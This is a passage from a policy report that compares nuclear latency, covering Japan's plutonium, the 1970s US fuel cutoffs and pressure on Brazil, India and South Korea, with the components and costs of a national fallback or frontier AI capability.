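This disagreement is partly about what "hedging" means. *Dynamic institutionalization* uses the political scientist Scott Sagan's definition, a deliberate government action to make a later weapons program easier. Levite's definition also covers a state that only appears to maintain a viable weapons option. A government that inherited a plutonium stockpile and found it useful not to discourage speculation about weapons would be hedging by Levite's definition, but perhaps not by Sagan's.

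### The case for fuel insurance

Hughes thinks fear of losing imported energy better explains Japan's plutonium program. Japan bought stakes in foreign oil fields, diversified its fuels and promoted efficiency for the same reason. Officials counted nuclear power as almost a domestic source because reprocessing could eventually supply much of the fuel. The people who run the program also stand to lose a lot if Japan builds a bomb. Japan's contracts with uranium suppliers require peaceful use, so it could lose the fuel for its reactors if it broke them. When some politicians called for a debate on nuclear weapons after North Korea's 2006 test, the nuclear industry objected that even a debate could endanger its reprocessing plans.

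The Japan Atomic Energy Commission still argues that plutonium helps insure Japan's fuel supply. Japan depends on foreign companies for most of the steps that turn uranium into fuel, and few countries can do the conversion and enrichment. The commission estimates that 1,000 kilograms of spent fuel can yield about 100 kilograms of MOX fuel and 130 kilograms of fuel from recovered uranium.

By those figures, recycling would replace less than a quarter of the original fuel, and Rokkasho isn't meant to reprocess the MOX fuel after use. Japan has none of the commercial breeder reactors that would have made the scheme worthwhile, and in 2016 it decided to scrap its prototype, Monju. Rokkasho had cost about $22 billion by 2013. A country worried only about interruptions in supply could have bought several years' worth of ordinary fuel and stored it. Energy security therefore explains why Japan started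 the recycling program better than it explains why Japan has continued it.

### The case for a by-product of domestic politics

Acton attributes the build-up to local bargains. Before Rokkasho accepted any spent fuel, the village and prefecture obtained a promise that all of it would be removed if Japan gave up reprocessing. By 2015, about 3,000 tons had accumulated there, with nowhere else to go. The governor at the time threatened to close the prefecture's ports to Japanese waste returning from Britain and France if the plant didn't open. In 2012 the national government seriously considered ending the project but backed down under this pressure.

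The utilities had little choice either. Their reactors have small storage pools because the designers expected spent fuel to go to a reprocessing plant, and a reactor with a full pool has to shut down. Utilities couldn't legally use the money they had set aside for spent fuel to bury it unprocessed. Communities near reactors often refused dry storage casks because they feared the fuel would stay forever. So even an official with no interest in weapons and no faith in breeders had good reasons to continue with Rokkasho.

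*Dynamic institutionalization* calls this lock-in, meaning that a policy outlasts its original reasons. The historian Akira Kurosaki likewise counts bureaucratic inaction among the reasons Japan kept its latent capability.

The table compares the three readings with facts that outsiders can observe.

| What outsiders can see | Weapons option | Fuel insurance | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
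| Some officials have praised the program as a deterrent | Fits well | Doesn't explain it | Fits if they were defending the industry |
| 78 percent of the plutonium is in Europe | Odd, though 9.9 tons is ample for an arsenal | Fits, since it is waiting to become fuel | Fits |
| Rokkasho is almost 30 years late | Fits only if the existing stock is enough | Fits badly | Fits well |
| Reactors burned no new plutonium in 2025 | Fits | Fits badly | Fits well |
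| Japan publishes its holdings to the kilogram | Fits, since a deterrent has to be visible | Fits | Fits |

Domestic politics is the best explanation for Japan's plutonium stock, and probably the main reason it has lasted so long. But a future cabinet could decide that it wanted a weapons option without any of these facts changing.

### Latency as a diplomatic lever

Japan can also use its latency without ever intending to build a bomb. In 1971 Takuya Kubo, a senior defense official, wrote that nuclear weapons would be of little use to Japan because it was small and crowded. He still recommended that Japan be able to develop them at any time, because then "the United States will get worried" about proliferation and want to keep protecting Japan.

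The central argument of Albessard's 2022 study is that Japan is deliberately ambiguous about nuclear weapons, both to discourage aggression from China and North Korea and to press Washington for stronger guarantees. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told American officials in 1964 and 1965 that Japan might want nuclear weapons now that China had them, and President Johnson privately assured him of protection. Foreign Minister Taro Aso hinted at Japan's capability after North Korea's 2006 test, and the US secretary of state came to Tokyo to reaffirm the American commitment. It isn't certain that the hints led to the promises, since the United States had its own reasons to reassure an ally after each test.

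If Japan's plutonium stock does give it leverage, withdrawing protection becomes riskier for the provider, because an abandoned Japan might arm itself. That leverage would be the same whether a strategist planned the stock or it accumulated because of promises to a village.

Rivals may draw the worst conclusion from the same hints. *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line* (2026), a December commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, traced Japan's "wild ambitions" for nuclear weapons back to a 1952 proposal for a research institute. The newspaper has a strong motive to portray Japan this way, but the 1952 proposal was real.

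The commentary responded to a real debate over the three non-nuclear principles Japan has had since 1967, which are not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let them into the country. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi declined to confirm that a revision of the national security strategy would leave the principles unchanged, and a month later the press reported that one of her advisers favored nuclear weapons for Japan. In October 2026 she told parliament that the government still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about how the new security documents would word them, as Xinhua reported in *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). The documents are due by the end of 2026.

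Albessard's 2026 study finds that the debate is mostly about three other ideas: letting American nuclear weapons enter Japan, sharing control of them as some NATO members do, and building nuclear-powered submarines. He sees these more as attempts to strengthen the alliance than as steps toward a Japanese bomb. In a 2023 survey, 46 percent of Japanese wanted to keep all three of the country's non-nuclear principles, and 39 percent wanted to revise the ban on letting weapons in. None of the ideas would use the plutonium, but a worried neighbor will probably judge the stockpile in light of the debate, and may fear it more in 2026 than in 2016 even though its size has hardly changed.

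### What this implies for AI

In the terms introduced for AI, the plutonium is a fallback if Japan keeps it as fuel insurance and breakout capacity if Japan keeps it as a weapons option. On the domestic explanation it is neither, and Japan keeps it only because giving it up has proved too awkward. Scholars still disagree about which explanation is right, even with leaked studies, declassified papers and decades of interviews to draw on.

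A provider would have much less evidence for judging why a recipient wanted a new data center. The government might want it as a fallback, as a way back to frontier training, or because it had promised jobs to a poor region, and different ministries might have different reasons. The provider would often be wrong if it treated every such project as preparation for a breach, but accepting every innocent explanation would leave it with no protection against a later government that used the machines for something else. Once a region depended on the data center for jobs and tax revenue, closing it could be as difficult as closing Rokkasho.

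Inspectors can answer the narrower question of how Japan is using the material now. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. Inspectors can check this more easily because they can weigh plutonium. Japan's Cabinet Office reports that the 2025 accounts for the reprocessing plants were off by 3.2 kilograms, on a stock of 3.8 tons. Inspectors could count AI chips just as carefully, but they couldn't learn from the count what the chips had been computing.

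Plutonium also lasts much longer than AI hardware. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) puts the recent loss from radioactive decay at about 0.05 tons, or roughly a tenth of a percent of the stock. Chips age far faster, and frontier AI keeps advancing, so a large AI reserve is less likely than a plutonium stock to last without deliberate upkeep.

The biggest difference is political. The United States tolerated this latency in a close ally that accepted strict inspections, and it might be far less patient with training clusters in a country it didn't trust. It also gave Japan both nuclear fuel and military protection. *Dynamic institutionalization* attributes Japan's restraint to the judgment that the American nuclear umbrella, as long as it stays credible, serves Japan better than its own bomb would. Most AI proposals offer access to models and chips, which is more like the fuel than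 the military protection. Japan's long record of restraint is therefore poor evidence that supplying useful technology would be enough to restrain a recipient.

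## What recipients did when nuclear supply or protection became uncertain

Japan never lost its American fuel, so its history can't show what a recipient does when supply fails. Several other countries faced that problem in the 1970s, when the United States was the main seller of enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc. Within a few years it stopped accepting fuel orders, added conditions to old agreements and held back fuel for two reactors in India. It also withdrew some of the troops protecting South Korea. If doubtful supply leads recipients to build their own capacity, these countries should have done so. But there is also good evidence that some states gave up weapons programs because they depended on the United States and it threatened to abandon them.

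### The 1974 halt to new enrichment contracts

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Enrichment raises that share to 2 or 3 percent for most power reactors and to more than 90 percent for weapons. A country that builds an enrichment plant to secure its reactor fuel therefore also gains some latency.

In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which sold uranium enrichment from three government plants, ran short of capacity. According to a 1975 account by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, the commission had told customers to sign long-term contracts by June 30, 1974, if they needed a first delivery before mid-1982. It suspended signing on June 9 because its plants could fuel reactors with a combined capacity of at most 320,000 megawatts. It had already signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts and had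 requests for another 91,000.

In August the commission gave firm contracts to all 15 waiting American customers but offered them for only 33 of the 78 foreign requests. For the other 45, the contracts would take effect only if US regulators approved recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. Three days before he left office, President Nixon promised to supply these customers even without that approval. The commission then stopped taking new orders for almost four years. During the earlier suspension it had made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran because Nixon had promised them fuel, so customers could also see that access depended partly on diplomacy.

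None of the 45 unmet requests involved an accusation of wrongdoing. Some historians say India's nuclear test in May 1974 also contributed to the halt, but GAO's figures suggest that the shortage alone could have caused it.

European governments had begun looking for alternatives well before this. West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands founded the enrichment consortium Urenco in 1970, and France was planning a multinational plant of its own, Eurodif. According to *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021), West Germany had an additional motive. The Paris Accords of 1954 barred it from enriching uranium on its own territory, and a joint venture with its neighbors offered a way around the ban.

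In March 1974 the commission's Brussels office reported that European utilities had little interest in American contracts, partly because they wanted to buy from the new European plants. At the end of May it still expected requests for only seven reactors. A month later it had requests for 33, including ten from West Germany and eight from France. GAO couldn't fully explain the rush, but Urenco had fallen behind schedule and the oil crisis had led several governments to plan more reactors. So when the halt came, customers were already hedging by turning to the European plants, but had just realized that those plants wouldn't be ready in time.

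Over the next few years the shortage became a glut. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) reported that the United States was running its plants at about 40 percent of capacity. GAO expected that by the mid-1980s foreign plants might be able to meet all the foreign demand then under contract to the United States. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law article, concludes that the American monopoly may have been bound to erode but that US policy hastened its end. The dates support that view. The halt gave European suppliers almost four years in which their main competitor turned customers away, though it can't explain why Europe started building.

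### Brazil's deal with West Germany

A year after the halt, on June 27, 1975, Brazil agreed to buy eight power reactors from West Germany over 15 years, along with the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. Bandarra puts the value at about 12 billion marks, which made it the largest single export order in German history. GAO concluded that the halt and American limits on exporting enrichment technology had "strongly influenced" Brazil. According to the Wilson Center's *Brazil's 1975 Nuclear Agreement with West Germany*, a set of archival documents with commentary, the halt cemented a belief in Brazil that the United States was unreliable and seemed to be deliberately stalling Brazil's nuclear program.

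But Brazil had wanted enrichment for two decades. A Brazilian admiral ordered centrifuges from a German university in 1953–54, and the United States had them seized before delivery. In April 1971 the diplomat Paulo Nogueira Batista reported secretly on French and German enrichment technology and argued that the countries that mastered it would form a powerful oligopoly.

In the secret *Memorandum, Information for the President of Brazil, No. 055/74*, written a week after the commission offered its conditional contracts, General Abreu (1974) recommended industrial cooperation with West Germany. The president approved the recommendation the same day. Abreu traced the negotiations to a presidential decision of May 6 to look for a foreign partner for an enrichment plant in Brazil. That decision came twelve days before India's test and more than a month before the halt, which Abreu didn't mention.

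*We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* (Patti and Spektor 2020) describes several other pressures on Brazil. The country imported almost all its oil, so the price shock of 1973 threatened the economic growth on which the military government depended. The United States had sold Brazil a reactor in 1971 but refused to include enrichment or reprocessing. Brazil had also rejected the NPT, partly because its leaders wanted to keep open the option of building a nuclear explosive. A guaranteed supply of American fuel would not have changed that last motive. The halt probably made Brazil more determined to leave its American supplier and more willing to accept a poor bargain elsewhere, but it didn't create its nuclear ambitions.

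Brazil's bargain with West Germany turned out to be poor. Brazil wanted gas centrifuges, a proven way to enrich uranium. The Netherlands and Britain vetoed their export through Urenco, and American officials also pressed West Germany to withhold them. Brazil instead got the jet nozzle process, which was experimental and used far more electricity, and had to accept stricter inspections than the NPT required. The joint program had almost stopped by the end of the decade, and its first reactor didn't start operating until 2000.

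In 1978 Brazil began a parallel program, outside international inspection, to develop its own enrichment process, a nuclear-powered submarine and nuclear explosives. The Wilson Center's historians attribute this partly to the trouble that American pressure had caused for the German deal. That deal was a hedge open to inspectors, and the United States helped to push Brazil toward an uninspected one by obstructing it.

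This may have been avoidable. At a meeting in February 1978, President Geisel and his foreign minister admitted that Brazil might join the NPT if that was necessary to get the technology. Nobody knows whether they would have followed through, but they were at least willing to consider trading a promise of restraint for it.

### New conditions on old agreements

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 rested on a bargain much like the ones now proposed for AI. The United States would guarantee fuel to countries with sound nonproliferation policies, giving them less reason to build enrichment or reprocessing plants. But the act also changed the terms for countries that already had agreements. From March 1980, a state without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities before it could receive American nuclear exports. The president also had to try to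 renegotiate existing agreements, partly to gain a veto over reprocessing any fuel used in an American-supplied reactor, even fuel from another supplier.

Euratom had never given the United States a veto over the reprocessing of all its American fuel. Under the act, exports could continue for two years if Euratom agreed within a month to renegotiate. Euratom refused, and the exports stopped. In July 1978 it offered to "discuss" the agreements, provided that reprocessing stayed off the agenda until an international study was finished. The United States accepted, and exports resumed. Almost three years later, Euratom still hadn't agreed to formal negotiations, and the president was extending its exemption a year at a time.

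The cutoff did not get the United States what it wanted, and it damaged trust. In 1979 staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, warned that Europeans saw US policy as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive" and might seek more independence. European officials later told GAO that they had less confidence in American supply than before the act, and that the changing conditions and licensing delays were speeding up their efforts to find other suppliers, invest in their own production and stockpile fuel.

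Other customers tried to protect themselves through their contracts, which was much cheaper than building an enrichment plant. South Korea insisted on the right to cancel its purchase of Westinghouse reactors if the export licenses came late. Taiwan, which had bought all six of its reactors from American companies, invited international bids for the first time. It required each bidder's government to commit to issuing the export licenses and to guarantee enrichment for the plant's 40-year life.

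Argentina went further and chose a German reactor that runs on natural uranium, which the US Commerce Department saw as a way to avoid needing enriched fuel. GAO was less sure, because Argentina had plenty of uranium and had already bought two similar reactors. GAO had the same difficulty with most of its cases, because buyers had several reasons for what they did and American manufacturers had an interest in blaming regulation for lost sales. The American share of reactor capacity exported to the non-communist world fell from 86 percent in 1970–73 to 45 percent in 1974–77 and 39 percent in 1978–80, so most of the decline came before the act. GAO concluded it couldn't measure the act's effect.

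GAO also found some evidence against the idea that doubtful supply leads to a rush for self-sufficiency. Officials had predicted that other countries would push to acquire enrichment and reprocessing plants, but GAO thought this push had "abated somewhat" by 1981. Nuclear power was growing more slowly than expected, and the new European plants had made fuel easy to buy. GAO noted that a country with several possible suppliers would find it hard to justify building its own enrichment plant. Competition therefore reduced the need to hedge, but it also took away much of the provider's leverage. *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* (1980) called reliance on American enrichment as a nonproliferation tool "an outdated idea".

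### Fuel for Tarapur

Under a 1963 agreement, the United States supplied fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and India promised to use no other enriched uranium there until 1993. India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a different reactor that the IAEA didn't inspect, gave the United States a reason to act.

The Indian government told the Lok Sabha (1980), the lower house of parliament, that American fuel deliveries were fairly regular until early 1978 and that long delays followed. One shipment of 7.6 tonnes, due in September 1977, waited while the U.S. Congress debated the new law. President Carter came to Delhi in January 1978 and promised parliament that the fuel would arrive. Once the law's inspection rule took effect in 1980, however, India could comply only by opening all its nuclear facilities to inspection. It refused, and accused the United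 States of breaking the 1963 agreement.

In June 1980 Carter authorized the export of nearly 40 tonnes of fuel anyway. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, he told Congress that withholding it would seriously harm American nonproliferation aims. The agreement that supplied American fuel to Tarapur also provided for inspections there, and India might have stopped accepting them if the United States had broken its side.

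The two governments eventually found a substitute supplier in France. India's foreign minister told the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1982), that the United States had proposed the arrangement in July 1982, and the first French fuel arrived in May 1983. Meanwhile, an American embargo on spare parts had caused each reactor to be downgraded from 210 to 160 megawatts, Business India (1993) reported. In 1993 France also decided to stop supplying fuel, and some Indian officials suspected a ploy to make India sign the NPT, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993).

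Tarapur suggests that existing domestic capacity reduces the effect of a cutoff. The United States could make two reactors run badly, but it couldn't do enough damage to change India's policy. In 1981, GAO described India as virtually free of the need for foreign help to produce nuclear power. Because India already had most of this capacity, Tarapur is weak evidence that a cutoff creates it.

### South Korea and the American troops

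A security guarantee is also a revocable benefit. A country that relies on an ally's army can save money and forgo certain weapons, but the ally can bring its troops home.

In 1970 the Nixon administration told South Korea that it would begin withdrawing American forces, as part of a policy of asking Asian allies to do more for their own defense. A division left in 1971. APLN's *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (2020) traces the country's weapons program to the decision to withdraw, which led President Park Chung Hee to look for another way to deter North Korea. His government tried to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have given it plutonium.

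American intelligence reports differed on whether South Korean President Park Chung Hee wanted nuclear weapons or only the option to build them. A secret report to Henry Kissinger, in the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017), claimed that Park had told scientists to build bombs by 1977. A CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* says he authorized the program in late 1974 to gain a long-term nuclear option. If the CIA was right, Park was hedging at first. The United States opposed the program in either case.

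The Ford administration put strong pressure on Park and also tried to get his suppliers to cooperate. Canada and France both did, according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. In January 1976 Park ended the talks with France to avoid friction with his American ally, and in December he suspended the whole weapons program.

American pressure mostly succeeded, as is often said, but the CIA documents show that some of the work continued after 1976, partly in response to the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and plans to pull out the remaining infantry division. (President Carter later halted most of the troop withdrawal.) A threat aimed at the program suspended it, but withdrawals that South Korea had done nothing to provoke helped start it and later helped keep part of it going.

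### When threats of withdrawal worked

The political scientist Nicholas Miller thinks sanctions have achieved much more than visible episodes like the suspension in Seoul suggest. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that they have rarely stopped a nuclear weapons program already under way but have deterred many states from starting one. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring the president, with some exceptions, to cut aid to countries that traded in reprocessing technology or in enrichment equipment outside IAEA safeguards. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

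In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) compares states that depended heavily on the United States with states that didn't, before and after the US threat of sanctions became credible. He finds that the dependent states became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons afterward, and that deterrence accounts for much of the worldwide decline in new programs. From case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan, he concludes that the threat can stop even an existing program if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of punishment. Otherwise, a state that starts a program has usually already decided that it can bear the sanctions.

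The historical record of sanctions can be misleading because of a selection effect, in which the states most sensitive to the threat of sanctions never appear among the cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 states are tempted to build a bomb and all face the same threat. Fifteen drop the idea. Five go ahead, the United States sanctions them all, and one of them gives up. A historian who looks only at actual sanctions will count one success in five, although 16 of the 20 states ended up without a bomb program.

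The opposite mistake is also possible in the invented example. If ten of the fifteen would have dropped the idea anyway, the threat changed the behavior of only six states. Miller tries to address this by comparing dependent and less dependent states, but dependence wasn't randomly assigned. Friends of the United States also got its protection, and the NPT was spreading during the same years. In 1981 GAO thought it too hard to tell whether American law had influenced these trends. Later scholars have been more confident. In ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, a discussion of Miller's later book, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on sanctions since the mid-1970s convincing and well supported.

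The evidence for hedging also has a selection problem. Historians write about Brazil because it signed a major nuclear contract, but a country that worried about its supply of American fuel in 1974 and did nothing left them much less to study.

*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) examines one case, West Germany from 1954 to 1969. Gerzhoy argues that German leaders kept doubting American protection and wanted nuclear weapons of their own, and that the United States stopped them by threatening to abandon them militarily. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that American protection made a German bomb unnecessary. On his account, a threat of abandonment works only if the ally depends on its patron for defense and believes that the protection will continue if it complies.

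The second condition matters for the general question because a patron that seems likely to leave regardless of what its ally does has little to threaten with. Doubt about whether the benefit will last therefore not only encourages hedging but also weakens the threat meant to deter it.

However, Miller and Gerzhoy both study decisions about nuclear weapons, and a state can give up weapons while keeping the means to build them. Gerzhoy shows that threats restrained West Germany, but the country also helped build an alternative to American enrichment supply by co-founding Urenco in 1970, a year after it signed the NPT. Miller's findings are good evidence that dependence can prevent a breach, but they don't show that dependent states gave up the means to commit one.

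### What separates the two groups of cases

The table compares the episodes on two points that might explain the different outcomes.

| Episode | Did the recipient's conduct prompt it? | Could the recipient turn elsewhere? | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment halt, Western Europe, 1974 | No | Yes, to its own consortia or the Soviet Union | Went on with plants it had already planned |
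| Enrichment halt, Brazil, 1974 | No | Yes, to West Germany | Bought the fuel cycle, then began an uninspected program |
| New US conditions, Euratom, 1978 | No breach, but a dispute over reprocessing | Increasingly | Refused to renegotiate and diversified |
| Tarapur, from 1978 | Yes | Yes, to France, with American agreement | Refused wider inspections |
| Troop withdrawal, South Korea, 1970–71 | No | No | Started a weapons effort |
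| Pressure on South Korea, mid-1970s | Yes | No, because France and Canada cooperated | Suspended the effort, though not completely |
| Pressure on West Germany, to 1969 | Yes | No | Gave up the bomb but joined Urenco |

When the United States withdrew something for its own reasons, the recipient could not earn it back. Brazil could not have relieved the shortage of American enrichment capacity by behaving better, and South Korea, which had not yet tried to build a bomb, could not have kept the departing American division by promising not to build one. This fits the earlier argument that a complying state mainly insures against the provider's discretion. By contrast, a threat aimed at a particular activity gives the recipient a choice, and South Korea and West Germany both chose to keep their protection.

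Although the United States was responding to something India had done, and the way to restore supply was clear, India needed the fuel too little to accept the terms. The threats that worked were against countries that depended on American forces for their survival and had no other protector, whereas fuel customers could usually find another seller. The pressure was much stronger when suppliers acted together, as they did over South Korea's reprocessing plant. But the Dutch and British veto on centrifuges for Brazil was also supplier cooperation, and Brazil responded by working in secret. It could take that risk because it didn't rely on a foreign army to protect it from invasion.

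What the United States asked for may matter as much as these other factors. It succeeded most clearly when it told vulnerable allies not to build bombs. It did much worse when it asked advanced economies to give up enrichment or reprocessing, which they regarded as legitimate industries and a source of energy security. Euratom wouldn't accept the new terms, and Japan kept its plant at Tokai. Asking a state not to develop frontier AI would resemble the second request at least as much as the first, because the technology has large civilian uses as well as military ones. Seven episodes, several involving the same countries, are too few to show how much each factor contributed. But a provider offering only AI services to a recipient that could buy them elsewhere would have far less leverage than the United States had over Seoul in 1976.

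## What a latent AI capability would consist of

Nuclear suppliers in the 1970s knew to worry about enrichment and reprocessing plants. No single facility matters as much in AI. A state that wanted to manage without its provider would need people who have trained large models, chips, data centers with power, model weights, data, and an institution that keeps all of these working together. It would need modest amounts of each for a fallback, and enormous amounts of some for breakout capacity.

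### A proposal for "AI latency" in Europe

In May 2026, a month before the American cutoff, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, proposed that Europe build latency on purpose. They think Europe can't afford to compete at the frontier, and they cite an estimate that a fully independent European technology stack would take $300 billion and a decade. But a Europe that only adopted foreign AI would have nothing to fall back on in a crisis. Their middle course is the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly if access to the best ones stops. It has five elements:

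1. A flagship program adapts leading open-weight models, partly through distillation (training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one), and keeps the expertise in a permanent lab. Their example is Singapore's SEA-LION program, which builds on Llama and Qwen models.
2. Governments invest in datasets and shared compute, so that Europe can do serious pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on its own soil.
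3. Europe trains and keeps people for every stage of the work, from preparing data to deployment.
4. Public bodies buy some open-source AI and practice switching between suppliers, so that they can replace a model in an emergency.
5. The participating governments agree in advance on what counts as a crisis and would activate the rest.

Ward-Jackson and McBride emphasize this trigger. Their examples are sudden export restrictions, diverging regulation, and disrupted access to remote models in critical sectors. They want a commitment like Article 5 of the NATO treaty, because they expect paralysis if governments have to argue about the threshold during the crisis. They doubt that all of Europe would agree, so they would start with a coalition of willing countries that already have some capacity, such as France, where the company Mistral is based.

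The June order would have counted as a sudden export restriction under their test. But nobody could have trained a good replacement in the nineteen days before the more widely used model came back. Practice at switching suppliers would have helped more than anything else on the list.

Their clearest example of latency is Japan, which they say developed the industrial depth for rapid weaponization while remaining formally non-nuclear. Japan may not have planned this outcome, since its plutonium stock seems to owe much to promises made to a village. A government that deliberately sought the same latency might therefore not be following Japan's example.

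Japan had also promised not to build the weapon, whereas Europe has made no such promise about AI. Ward-Jackson and McBride propose latency as a source of resilience, outside any restraint agreement, so they do not need to distinguish a fallback from breakout capacity. Europe could activate their plan by deploying an open-weight model or by building a full-scale general-purpose one. If a restraint agreement capped training, deploying the open-weight model would be lawful, but building a new full-scale model might break the cap even if it were worse than the best American ones.

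### The components one by one

| Component | Use after a cutoff | Time to build | Who could deny it | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who have trained large models | Adapt a model, or restart frontier work | Years to train, months to hire | Employers who pay more | Staff numbers, but not what the staff know |
| Chips | Run models or train them | Depends on the seller; very long for a state that wants to make its own | The United States above all | Their number and wiring |
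| Powered data centers | House and run the chips | About two years for a gigawatt | Mostly domestic bodies, such as grid operators and permit offices | Buildings and power lines |
| Model weights | Provide a working model at once | Hours to download | Developers who stop publishing | Almost nothing, since a copy fits on a disk or two |
| Data | Fit a model to local language and services | Years, for good records | Few outsiders | Very little |
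| An institution | Keep the rest in working order | Years | The state's own treasury | Budgets, but not readiness |

People are probably the hardest component for an inspector to judge. An engineer who adapts open-weight models for a bank is practicing some of the skills a frontier project needs, but few people outside the leading companies have managed the largest training runs. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) sketches a frontier lab owned by a group of middle powers and staffed largely with former employees of those companies, because they bring their employers' methods with them. He warns that this may soon stop working as the companies compartmentalize their research.

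Some of the staff would be AI agents. Leicht expects agents to make up most of the workforce at a leading developer by 2027, and a project without its own frontier model has to rent them from abroad. He budgets $3 billion for this over the first 18 months. A recipient that left a restraint bargain would lose the rented agents just when it needed them to build a replacement. Open-weight agents could offset only part of the loss.

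Chips are the component over which a foreign government has the most power. Leicht thinks export controls on them would be very easy to apply, since the supply chain runs through one American firm, Nvidia, which has plenty of American buyers for anything it can't sell abroad.

Power is more of a domestic problem. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, puts the construction time of a gigawatt data center at about two years. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, built a financial model of data centers in different countries and found that speed in getting a site running affects returns more than electricity prices or tax breaks do. Germany, where projects take longest, came last in their ranking. A foreign provider can't do much to a recipient's permit office or grid, but the recipient may be slow without any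 outside help. (Governments can hurry when they want to. Leicht points out that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months during the 2022 gas crisis.)

Model weights are easy to get, so a government with any doubt about its provider has little reason not to keep copies. Data takes longer to gather, but the country already has much of what a fallback needs, such as records in the national language and examples of how an office handles its cases. Outputs from a stronger foreign model may be harder to get, because the developer can try to block distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs.

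A country could own all of this and still take months to restore a service if nobody had the job of keeping it ready. But a standing institution can also do harm. Leicht's April 2026 essay *Import Imperatives* describes how a national AI project can fail slowly while ministers still believe the problem is under control.

### What a fallback could run

A fallback doesn't need many chips. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), a handful of server racks can run a trillion-parameter model, even with eight copies sharing the load. A service for a whole government would need more chips, but Woodward and Rogoyski estimated that one would cost only tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

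How good such a fallback would be depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so it would keep growing if those releases stopped.

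Three months is at the low end of the published estimates. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used a different index and found an average lag of 4 months over the first months of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, in which case the private tests are a better guide to what a recipient would get. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

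The gap also seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that it matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had reported a gap of 4 to 7 months for slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

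Whether a six-month lag matters depends on the job. A tax office that was satisfied with its model in June could manage with an equally good one in December. Cyber defense is harder because attackers' tools keep improving. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that hadn't yet reached Firefox users and, without human input, built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. A model that trails by half a year can therefore do skilled security work for a recipient that has to rely on one, but anyone who wants to attack the recipient can download the same model.

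### What breakout capacity would cost

Leicht published his estimate for a frontier lab in the days after the June cutoff. He puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. His essay spreads the items across several sections, but they add up to about that:

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centers | 275–300 |
| Political support, such as electricity subsidies and payments to host regions | 80 |
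| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Temporary compute until the data centers open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The largest item is compute. Leicht assumes that the project would need about as much as one major American developer has scheduled. It would serve fewer customers than an American company but might do more research. He estimates at least 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. His price is roughly $50 billion a gigawatt, compared with almost $40 billion for the developers' own projects. He adds the premium because the buyers would be inexperienced and entering a crowded market.

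Leicht's project would need more than twice the power of all of Europe's AI compute by the end of 2026, which *Compute Forecast* estimates at about 2.3 gigawatts from public information about data centers. OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The staff bill covers about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical employees, and includes at least $10 billion to compensate recruits for the company shares they would give up by leaving. Leicht allows $10 billion for the senior researchers, but 150 people at the $5 million to $8 million a year he mentions would cost less than $5 billion over four years, a discrepancy that hardly affects the total.

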